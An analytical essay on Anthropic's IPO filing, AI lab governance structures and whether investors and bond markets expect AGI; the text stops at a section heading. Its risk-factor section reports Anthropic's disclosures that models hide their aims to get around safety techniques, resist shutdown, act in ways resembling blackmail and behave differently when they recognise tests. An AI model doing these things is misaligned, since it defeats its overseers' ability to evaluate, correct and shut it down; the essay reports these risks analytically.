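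The largest claim in Anthropic's prospectus is in the market section, where the company estimates that knowledge workers produced more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Anthropic also cites a forecast by the research firm International Data Corporation that AI investment will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031. The first figure is roughly the value of a year of office work, and the second is a total over several years, most of which would go to AI's users. Neither is money that Anthropic expects to receive. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, and four quarters at that level would come to $68 billion, or about 0.17% of $40 trillion.

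Companies often describe their market as generously as they can. Uber's 2019 prospectus, for example, put the potential market for personal transport at $5.7 trillion. But software companies usually count what customers spend on software, while Anthropic counts what people earn or produce by thinking. That measure is close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, expressed in dollars. Anthropic's $40 trillion figure should be irrelevant to an investor who expects Claude to remain a tool for office workers. The figure lets Anthropic suggest the scale of AGI without predicting that AGI will arrive.

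### AI that improves AI

Mowshowitz concludes that the core business plan in the prospectus is "closing the loop". Anthropic would use its models to do the research that produces better models, which would then do the research faster. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

In its S-1 risk factors, Anthropic writes that its models already write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". A model that behaved badly while doing this work could undermine it or introduce flaws into the next model's training. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Anthropic's admission that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims,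 so the company's ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result". Anthropic also warns that AI progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

In these passages, the company tells investors that it needs its plan to succeed and that success could make its product harder to control. It is difficult to think of another prospectus that makes both points. A drug company may warn that its new drug could fail or harm patients, but it doesn't usually add that success would make its next drug harder to test.

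The filing's claim about AI that builds its own successors looks more like the older talk of AGI than anything else in the document, and it is the filing's best evidence for the conviction account. Anthropic could have described the same work as ordinary automation, with software helping engineers write software, and had good commercial reasons to. Many buyers probably read it that way. But the claim also fits the capital account, because such a machine is the most valuable product anyone could promise, and promising it might attract the investors who care most about growth. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun's prediction that the company will spend the proceeds on "more compute to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals do".

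### Extinction as a risk factor

Anthropic's prospectus spends 93 of its 335 pages on risk factors. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that an earlier draft, which Reuters reviewed in September, had 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026 with a prospectus that spent 38 of its 277 pages on risk factors.

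Many of the 93 pages could appear in any technology company's filing, such as the warnings about competitors, regulators and losing key staff, but others are specific to AI companies. Anthropic writes that autonomous systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The September draft mentioned models that "resist shutdown" and behaviour "resembling blackmail", and said that a safety test shows less if the model recognises it as a test. Anthropic also warns that a catastrophe could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

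Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had asked in September how the lawyers would handle extinction, which it called "a doozy of a risk factor". Anthropic's filing refers to concerns that advanced AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponise it or let it operate with a great deal of autonomy. Anthropic acknowledges that these concerns exist "within our organization", which would be true even if the directors thought the concerns were unfounded.

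Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. In his view, it plays down the danger "quite a lot" and also plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

The founders' letter supports him on the wording. The founders put the benefits of AI in sentences that start with "We believe". The best-known warning comes much later in the document and belongs to nobody in particular. (The letter does include loss of control among its four risks, so the founders do not avoid the subject.)

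Anthropic's staff were speaking very differently at the time. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. The State of AI reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

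The State of AI argues that for five years talk of extinction had few consequences for Anthropic and helped set its products apart, but that the company would now have to state its beliefs in a document its directors sign. The argument is good, but it relies too much on the law. Hubinger's words had been widely reported, so leaving extinction out would have been reckless, since a buyer could have called it an important omission. The directors would have taken their lawyers' advice and included the warning whether or not they believed it, so neither the warning nor its length is good evidence of what they believe.

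The risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing protect it legally in disasters smaller than extinction, where shareholders would survive and could sue over their losses. Anthropic writes that a serious accident at any frontier lab could bring public anger and sweeping regulation, even if its own models were not at fault. Trevor Noren, an investment researcher quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), likewise says the more immediate question for investors is how misbehaving models would affect the company's ability to grow.

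### Did the claims shrink as the legal risk rose?

AI companies' promises about where AI is heading have shrunk. In 2019 OpenAI wrote about a world after AGI in which money might not matter. In 2023 Anthropic told private investors that the companies leading in 2025 and 2026 could become impossible to catch. In 2026, as one of those leaders, it had to warn the public that customers might switch to cheaper or open-source models.

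Legal exposure can't fully explain this change, because other things changed over the same years. Anthropic had almost no sales in early 2023, so it had to pitch investors on its future. By 2026 it could point to its revenue. The absence of the word "AGI" is even weaker evidence of legal caution, because Amodei has disliked the term for years and wrote in 2024 that it had gathered a lot of science-fiction baggage. OpenAI's prospectus would be a better test of whether legal review removes the term, but the company has put off its listing.

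A fairer comparison is between statements the same people made at about the same time under different legal rules. In 2025 Amodei called Anthropic the "fastest growing software company in history at the scale that it's at" in an interview for Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. Anthropic's first confidential draft made a similar claim, "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history", which was cut before the public version. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of all seven drafts, attributes the cut to SEC staff, whose comments had not yet been published. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, which makes a similar comparison, cautions that companies also change drafts for their own reasons.

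The September draft's phrase about catastrophic or existential risks stayed in, however, and the risk section grew from 80 pages to 93. The review process seems to remove boasts and leave warnings alone, as one would expect when regulators and lawyers are trying to protect buyers from disappointment. A prospectus will therefore contain fewer promises about AGI than a pitch deck even if the founders' beliefs haven't changed, because a founder can sincerely believe that AGI will arrive by 2030 and still be unable to substantiate it to a lawyer.

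The warnings about danger also became weaker, though not shorter. In September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The prospectus, a few weeks later, uses words like "could" and "concerns". Anthropic had called for a joint slowdown in June, but according to Mowshowitz, it makes clear in the filing that it won't slow down on its own. It will let outside evaluators into the company.

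Those who think AI companies promote AGI to attract capital could argue that the company gave vivid warnings in interviews and blog posts, where they made its product sound powerful, but toned them down when it had to stand behind its words and the warnings might have hurt it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long called this "doom marketing". In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei says that his concerns are genuine and that some of them "just can be verified now".

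On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus played down the dangers of AI, which counts against the idea that talk of catastrophe is meant to attract shareholders. The prospectus was Anthropic's best opportunity to market itself to investors, so if fear sold shares, the company should have put as much of it as possible into the filing. The law wouldn't have stopped it, since lawyers encourage warnings. Whoever drafted the filing apparently thought investors would prefer a normal company. Talk of catastrophe may still attract staff, customers and journalists.

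The conviction account has a different problem. If the founders do think there is a chance of 10% or more that AI destroys humanity, that would be the most important fact about the company, yet they told the public about it in a sentence that any sceptic could have agreed with. They may have had good reasons. Their lawyers would have advised such wording, Hubinger's and Amodei's estimates were already public, and a failed listing would have given the lead to rivals they trust less. But people who sincerely hold a belief can still understate it when they need money, just as people who doubt it can exaggerate it. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Η Anthropic μπορεί να βοηθήσει καλύτερα την ανθρωπότητα* (2026), a Greek version of a Reuters Breakingviews column, judges that the founders' commitment appears sincere. Much of its evidence is what they have promised to give away, which the filing records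 but which is their own commitment rather than their lawyers' wording.

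## Have mission statements and company structures held as the money grew?

Companies write pitch decks and prospectuses for potential investors, but they also have to state their purpose in documents that few investors read, such as a nonprofit's tax return or a certificate of incorporation. They update these documents over many years, so anyone can compare changes in the wording with the money coming in at the time.

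### OpenAI's tax returns

An American nonprofit must describe its mission on its annual tax return, Form 990. The tax authority can use the answer to judge whether the organisation still deserves its exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's answers for 2016 to 2024. The table pairs each change with the large funding event closest in time.

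| Tax year | Stated mission | Nearest funding event |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance "digital intelligence" for humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly | Founders' pledges, 2015 |
| 2018 | Drops the promises to work within a larger community and to share plans | For-profit arm and Microsoft's $1 billion, 2019 |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" after "humanity" | Microsoft's $1 billion, 2019 |
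| 2021 | Aims to build "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and to develop safe AI itself | Microsoft's second investment, 2021 |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" | Microsoft's $10 billion, January 2023 |
| 2023 | No change | Microsoft's $10 billion, January 2023 |
| 2024 | Keeps only the aim that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | $6.6 billion round, October 2024, or the restructuring, October 2025 |

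The last row has two events because OpenAI files each return after the year it covers. Sam Altman signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 on 17 November 2025, less than three weeks after the restructuring. Bizz Buzz's *From nonprofit idealism to corporate power* puts the completion of SoftBank's $41 billion investment about a month later. OpenAI has raised money so often that almost any edit would fall near a funding round, so the dates alone prove little.

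Most of the attention went to the word "safely", which is missing from the mission statement in OpenAI's 2024 return. Fortune (2026) wrote that the word had been in every earlier filing, but OpenAI did not add it until its 2022 return. The returns before that did promise "safe AI technology", so Fortune was right that the mission had lost its safety language. Further down the 2024 return, OpenAI still refers to building AI that "safely benefits humanity".

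The other deletion matters more to a dispute about money. OpenAI said in every tax return up to 2023 that it was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", though by then it had taken billions of dollars from Microsoft. The claim had long since stopped describing OpenAI as most people understood it, but it was still defensible for the nonprofit itself. In 2024 the nonprofit had one employee and revenue of $691,271, all but $4,433 of it from investments, while the business it controlled was selling billions of dollars' worth of AI.

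Legal tidying explains the 2024 edit at least as well as drift toward openly seeking profit does. The new sentence is almost exactly the mission in OpenAI's 2018 charter. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* quotes the certificate of OpenAI's restructured business, which uses the same words. Lawyers would want one mission in all three places. The 2021 edit looks more like learning, since by then OpenAI had built GPT-3 and had good reason to think it could make general-purpose AI itself.

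OpenAI's leaders already expected to abandon their promise of openness in the first year they made it to the tax authority. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever told Musk and Altman, in an email OpenAI published in 2024, that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term for recruitment. Drift, learning and the corrupting effect of money therefore don't explain why OpenAI dropped the promise, because its leaders had never fully meant it.

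### The promise to help a rival

Much more specifically, the charter commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made this commitment because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety.

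There is no public record of OpenAI invoking this promise. The closest it came was in November 2023, when its board had just dismissed Altman and reportedly approached Dario Amodei about merging with Anthropic. He declined, and the directors did not publicly connect the approach with the charter.

OpenAI hasn't clearly broken the promise either. It decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and the promise doesn't cover a rival that is behind it. Amodei has suggested that AGI could come as early as 2026, so a reader of the charter might have expected OpenAI at least to discuss whether his company qualified. OpenAI could answer that it was just as close. Every leading lab can say that in a tight race, so the promise would probably never apply in the situation it was written for. Nobody outside OpenAI can enforce it, and the company has given up nothing by keeping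 it in the charter.

### Who can overrule OpenAI's management

From 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit board governed the for-profit arm and could dismiss its chief executive, and no investor could outvote it. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

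The board kept its legal authority, but it couldn't govern a company whose staff were threatening to leave for Microsoft. Many of those employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Either loyalty to Altman or the wish to protect that sale would have been reason enough to sign the letter threatening to leave.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit as a wealthy shareholder that no longer controlled it. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Under the October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. Later investments have probably reduced these percentages. The foundation's control doesn't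 depend on its share, because it has the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. It kept that right mainly because the two attorneys general could have blocked the deal, so the outcome is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders wanted.

The weakness is that mostly the same people sit on the boards of the nonprofit and the company. Altman signed the nonprofit's tax return as its director, president and chief executive, and he also runs the company. OpenAI counts eight of the nonprofit's nine voting directors as independent, but nearly all of them are also directors of the company, so the nonprofit would have to overrule its own directors to overrule the company's board.

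On paper, OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty than Anthropic's on questions of safety and security. CNA reports that on these questions they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. Anthropic's directors must balance investors, the people its conduct affects and its public benefit. The law protects them if they make an informed, disinterested decision, whichever of the three they favor.

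Very few people can enforce either duty. A public benefit corporation must report on its mission at least every two years, but the law requires no independent audit. Only shareholders can sue the board for neglecting the mission, and they need 2% of the stock or $2 million worth. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, $2 million is about 0.00013% of Anthropic, so a wealthy campaigner could qualify. But Delaware courts have decided few such cases, so it is unclear how much neglect a judge would tolerate. Public benefit status does help a company resist a buyer. Earlier in 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that a public benefit corporation up for sale doesn't have to take the highest reasonable price.

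### Anthropic's single sentence

Anthropic was never a nonprofit, so it files no mission with the tax authority. Its equivalent is the public benefit clause in its certificate of incorporation. According to Willison (2026), the first certificate, from 2021, committed the company to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 ends with "for the long term benefit of humanity". The May 2026 certificate has the same wording. Anthropic repeats the clause in its prospectus, changing only the grammar, and calls it the "Company Purpose".

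The amount of money the company raised grew far more than the clause changed. The November 2026 listing and the private sale alongside it raised roughly a thousand times as much as the company's first funding round.

Anthropic's record looks much better than OpenAI's, but its clause was easier to keep, and an unchanged mission is good evidence of commitment only if the company could have been caught breaking it. OpenAI had promised to share its plans and to be free of any need for profit, and people could eventually see that it was doing neither. Anthropic promised to be responsible and left itself to judge what that means. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause, without having to change the clause. Google's "Don't be evil", which appeared in its 2004 prospectus, was equally hard to break. By 2011 the Federal Trade Commission was charging Google with deceptive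 breaches of its users' privacy, according to the Los Angeles Times column.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic thought a public benefit clause was too weak. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the legal form allows directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answer to the public. So in 2023 the company created a trust with five trustees and gave it a special share, Class T, that lets it elect some of the directors. The trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits, as Anthropic repeated in 2026 when former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined them. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

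Anthropic designed the trust to gain power as the company grew. The trust would at first elect one of five directors and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising milestones, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). This worked roughly as planned for a while. By October 2026 the trust elected four of the board's seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. But one of those four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May, so the trustees had let their majority lapse in the months before the listing. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties.

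The listing changed the arrangement again. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains that the trust now elects three directors and the ordinary shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust elects most of its board, and it is using the exemption to give a seat to Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports.

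| Who | Votes on general shareholder matters | Power over the board |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' company (one Class F share) | 50.1% | Decides the election of three directors |
| Public shareholders (Class A) | At most 49.9% | Can't win an election the founders oppose |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (one Class T share) | None | Elects and removes three directors; nominates a seventh |
| Business partners (Class N) | None, with legal exceptions | None |
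| Employees (Class E) | Limited matters only | Little or none |

If the trustees decided that Dario Amodei was neglecting safety, they couldn't dismiss him themselves, because only the board can do that. They could replace their own three directors with people who agreed with them, but they would still need a fourth vote. The three directors whom the founders elect would probably support him, leaving the decision to the seventh, whom the trustees couldn't replace without the founders' consent. The founders likewise can't remove the trust's three directors. If the board deadlocked, Amodei would keep his job.

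Under the certificate that loops examined, the trust had four seats without any such condition, so it appears to have lost some power in the same month that Anthropic raised more money than ever before. The loss may be smaller than it seems, because a separate voting agreement, unpublished in October, might already have limited whom the trust could appoint. The trust agreement was also unpublished, and loops presumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. If founders' votes count towards that majority, outside investors couldn't abolish the trust without the founders' support.

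Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought in 2023 that the company could have a crisis like OpenAI's, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trustees would face the same obstacle as OpenAI's directors, because Anthropic's employees also own valuable shares and could leave.

### The founders' share

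The seven founders hold their 50.1% through Founder LLC, where each has one vote. Any four can direct the whole block, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, so Dario Amodei can't control it alone. If no majority agrees, the block generally follows the votes of the public shareholders, according to the news site Libnanews' summary of the final prospectus.

The founders' voting power stays the same when Anthropic issues more shares, regardless of how many shares they own. Each founder had between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares at the end of September, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth and could do so without losing control. Their power ends only if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, and then only after another 450 days.

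This arrangement makes sense if the founders mean what they say. Shareholders who wanted faster growth couldn't replace them, and nobody could buy the company over their objections. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its purpose, and founders might not do that if they could lose their jobs for it.

The same votes protect founders who neglect the mission or run the company badly. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports Anthropic's warning that the founders' interests may differ from other shareholders' and that the structure makes directors harder to remove. Zuckerberg holds a voting majority at Meta without any trust or public benefit clause, and he had it years before he took an interest in AGI. A founder who cared only about power would want the Class F share as much as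 one who feared for humanity.

The trust is better evidence of sincerity, because someone who wanted only power would have little reason to let outsiders choose three or four of his directors. Anthropic set it up in 2023, when the company was small and badly needed money. The seventh seat counts against the founders, though perhaps only a little. They had watched OpenAI's board nearly destroy that company in a weekend, and they might sincerely want to protect the mission from the trustees' mistakes as well as from shareholders. But that would mean asking everyone to trust their judgement over that of the people they chose to oversee them.

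The structure has also had no obvious cost for them. Axios suggested in June that public benefit status might lead some investors to discount the shares, but they rose 38% on their first day of trading.

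## Do investors act as if they expect AGI?

Investors backed Anthropic despite its unusual structure, but that doesn't show why they invested. Someone who buys a stake in an AI lab may expect AGI, may want the lab as a customer, or may like its sales growth. Their motives matter because the capital account of the AI race depends on AGI talk being what brings in the money. A good way to sort investors is to ask what each would be left with if AGI never came.

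| Investor and company | Sum and date | Terms that limit the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital funds in Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion, September 2024; $2 billion, April 2025 | Not published |
| SoftBank and partners in OpenAI | Up to $40 billion, agreed March 2025 | SoftBank could cut the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year |
| Thrive Capital and others in OpenAI | $6.6 billion, October 2024 | Investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years |
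| Amazon in Anthropic | $8 billion, 2023 to 2024 | Loans that convert into shares |
| Amazon in OpenAI | $50 billion, early 2026 | $15 billion at once, the rest only if OpenAI met certain conditions |
| Nvidia and Microsoft in Anthropic | Up to $15 billion, November 2025 | Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing |

### Investors who bet on AGI itself

Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2024 that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence, which he expected within about ten years and described as ten thousand times as smart as a person. In October 2025, SoftBank sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion, partly to fund its investment in OpenAI. The sale moved money from a company that profits whichever lab wins into one of the competing labs. Son committed another $30 billion to OpenAI in early 2026.

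Few investors have staked so much of their own company on their stated beliefs. But Son also put more than $10 billion into WeWork, an office-rental business, so he makes enormous bets on founders who impress him even when AGI isn't involved.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published Situational Awareness, an essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He then started a hedge fund of the same name, and by the summer of 2025 he was managing more than $1.5 billion. The fund buys shares in companies that make chips, supply electricity or run data centres, and makes smaller bets against industries that AI might leave behind. Some of its backers agreed to lock up their money for years. These investments fit a belief in AGI well, but the largest would also pay off if companies merely kept building data centres, so an investor could have made them without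 expecting AGI.

Safe Superintelligence is the closest thing to a pure test of whether investors expect AGI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. Investors gave it $1 billion within three months and valued it at $32 billion the following April. It still had no revenue in June 2026, according to *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook. Its backers therefore cannot have invested because its sales were growing.

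A venture capitalist who thought superintelligence very unlikely this decade could still have invested rationally. Suppose the company would be worth $5 trillion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. At a price of $32 billion, an investor breaks even with a chance of success of about 1 in 150, ignoring the wait and any shares the company issues later. Investors probably wouldn't lose everything if it failed, because other companies will pay for a team like this. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025 and, when Sutskever refused, hired his co-founder Daniel Gross.

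### Investors who sell to the labs

Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft get something from a lab that a pension fund doesn't, because the lab spends much of the money on their chips and cloud services. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends it all on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia keeps roughly 70 cents of each dollar of chip sales after the cost of making them, so about $7 billion comes back as profit and the shares have really cost it $3 billion. (If the lab would have bought the chips anyway with someone else's money, the discount is an illusion.)

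These investors tend to tie their money to purchases or conditions. In September 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. They never completed the deal, and Nvidia committed $30 billion the next year instead. Amazon's conditions for paying OpenAI the last $35 billion reportedly included a stock market listing or the achievement of AGI. If so, Amazon treated AGI as one of two events that would make OpenAI worth more, and a listing without AGI could meet that condition.

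Amazon's loans to Anthropic gave Amazon a creditor's claim if Anthropic failed and a shareholder's profit if it succeeded. Google accepted weaker terms. Court filings in 2025 showed that it owned 14% of Anthropic, could not own more than 15%, and had no votes or board seat. A company that expected Anthropic to build AGI and wanted to control it would have been unhappy with those terms, but Google may have accepted them because it also had DeepMind and because competition regulators were watching.

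Rolfes describes Amazon and Google as Anthropic's largest investors and its largest sources of revenue. Before the prospectus came out, Rolfes estimated that they might account for 15% to 30% of its sales. If either lost interest, Anthropic would lose both an investor and a sales channel. Amazon's and Google's investments are therefore good evidence that they expect Anthropic to be a large customer for years. They would have made much the same investments in a lab whose founders had never mentioned AGI, if it bought as much computing.

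### Investors who buy growth

Most of the remaining money comes from people who want a share of a fast-growing business. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.58 billion in 2025, and in the first nine months of 2026 it was more than seven times its 2025 total.

Even Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who has an obvious interest in praising Anthropic, talks about it as a growth business. Two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, he told CNBC that he hadn't seen anything like the pace of its growth in recent memory and that Amazon planned to hold its Anthropic shares for a long time, Asianet Newsable reports.

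Growth investors need to believe in AGI only if they think the growth can't continue without it. We can't tell from what they say whether they expect AGI, since a fund manager who privately does might find it easier to talk to clients about revenue. Economists have therefore looked for signs that investors expect AGI in markets where nobody is trying to impress anyone.

### Real interest rates as a test

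Government bonds are a good place to look for signs that investors expect AGI because their payments don't depend on whether any AI company succeeds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI. They define transformative AI as AI that either pushes world economic growth above 30% a year or wipes out humanity.

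Their reasoning is that people save so that they'll have something later. Someone who expects to be far richer in twenty years has little reason to save now, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer more to get their money. The textbook version of this is

r = ρ + m + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. With 1% impatience, no extinction risk, γ of 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. With growth of 30% it is 31%.

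Chow and colleagues support the link between growth and interest rates with data from inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates over the next 10 to 20 years tended to go with higher growth over those years. The researchers concede that this is only a correlation and that the data points overlap. Surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries gave similar results.

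The method works better with interest rates than with share prices, because extinction would make shares worthless while growth might make them valuable, so expectations of the two could cancel out. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues concluded that low long-term rates mean either that transformative AI is a long way off or that markets are badly wrong about it.

How much would rates have to rise? Suppose that after the transformation, for better or worse, a bond payment is worth nothing to its owner. If investors think there is a chance p of this before a bond matures in T years, they'll pay only 1 − p of its usual price, which raises its yearly yield by about −ln(1 − p)/T. In percentage points:

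| Chance of transformation before the bond matures | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |

Real bond yields are a much better test of whether investors expect AGI within ten years than within thirty. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at any such auction since July 2002, according to the German financial site report *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026). If investors thought there was a 50% chance of AI transformation by 2036, the part of that yield not due to AI would be about −4%, which is hard to believe in a growing economy. At a 10% chance, it would be an unremarkable 1.8%.

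The high yields of late 2026 have other possible explanations. *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026), from the same site, reports core inflation of 3.3%, economic growth of 4.3% in the third quarter and an expected rise in the Federal Reserve's rate. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin also said that AI companies' borrowing to build data centres was probably already pushing rates up. Such borrowing would raise rates whether or not the data centres led to AGI.

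Halperin thought interest rates ruled out a widespread belief in 30% growth within a decade or so, and he contrasted bond markets with the people in San Francisco staking tens of billions of dollars on it. He also said a rise to 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. This seriously limits the test, because AI could do most cognitive work as well as people and still take decades to raise growth to 30%, since companies, laws and buildings change slowly. Someone who expects AGI soon but expects it to spread slowly would find today's rates reasonable.

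Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, disputes the theory that expecting AGI would raise interest rates. In his model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most work and raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. This is partly because the gains go to shareholders, while the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds expect to lose out and save more. If he is right, low rates wouldn't show that investors doubt AGI, nor would rising rates show that they expect it.

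### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at how interest rates move when there is news about AI, rather than at their level. The latest version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi compared movements in US government bond yields, from several weeks before each release to several weeks after, with movements around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates.

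Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side, a movement this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. Over 30 days on either side, it would occur by chance about 13% of the time, which is much less convincing.

They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Its forecasters moved their date for general AI closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. The fall in yields came almost entirely around the 17 encouraging releases. The fall remained when the economists excluded any single release, and when they accounted for other economic news. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no consistent movement.

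Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues would predict if the releases made investors expect transformative AI. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors in aggregate do take the possibility seriously, because something about AI is moving the prices of bonds unrelated to AI. Both readings fit the data.

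The simple "No" is hard to accept because it implies that AI progress led investors to expect near-stagnation even as they paid more and more for AI companies. In the basic economic model, each release would have lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, so thirty releases would have lowered it by about 1.5 points, which is most of the normal US rate.

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author, offers a more optimistic explanation. Faster growth raises the American government's tax revenue much more than its spending, so its debt becomes safer and investors accept a lower yield. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and, if investors fully took it into account, cut yields by about 0.7 percentage points. The observed fall in yields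 would then reflect a tiny improvement in growth prospects. This explanation works only if Congress doesn't give away the extra revenue, as it gave away the surpluses of the late 1990s.

A wider sample weakens the result. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the net effect was roughly zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of AGI closer and those that pushed them back. Open and closed models use similar technology, so if investors were reacting to the approach of AGI, yields should have moved in the same direction around both. Investors may have been reacting to who would profit, or other events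 around the release dates may have moved yields.

The bond tests show little more than that the market does not confidently expect explosive growth or extinction within ten years. A minority of convinced investors could be right without moving yields, because even Son's tens of billions are tiny next to the US government's debt of about $32 trillion.

### What Anthropic's buyers paid for

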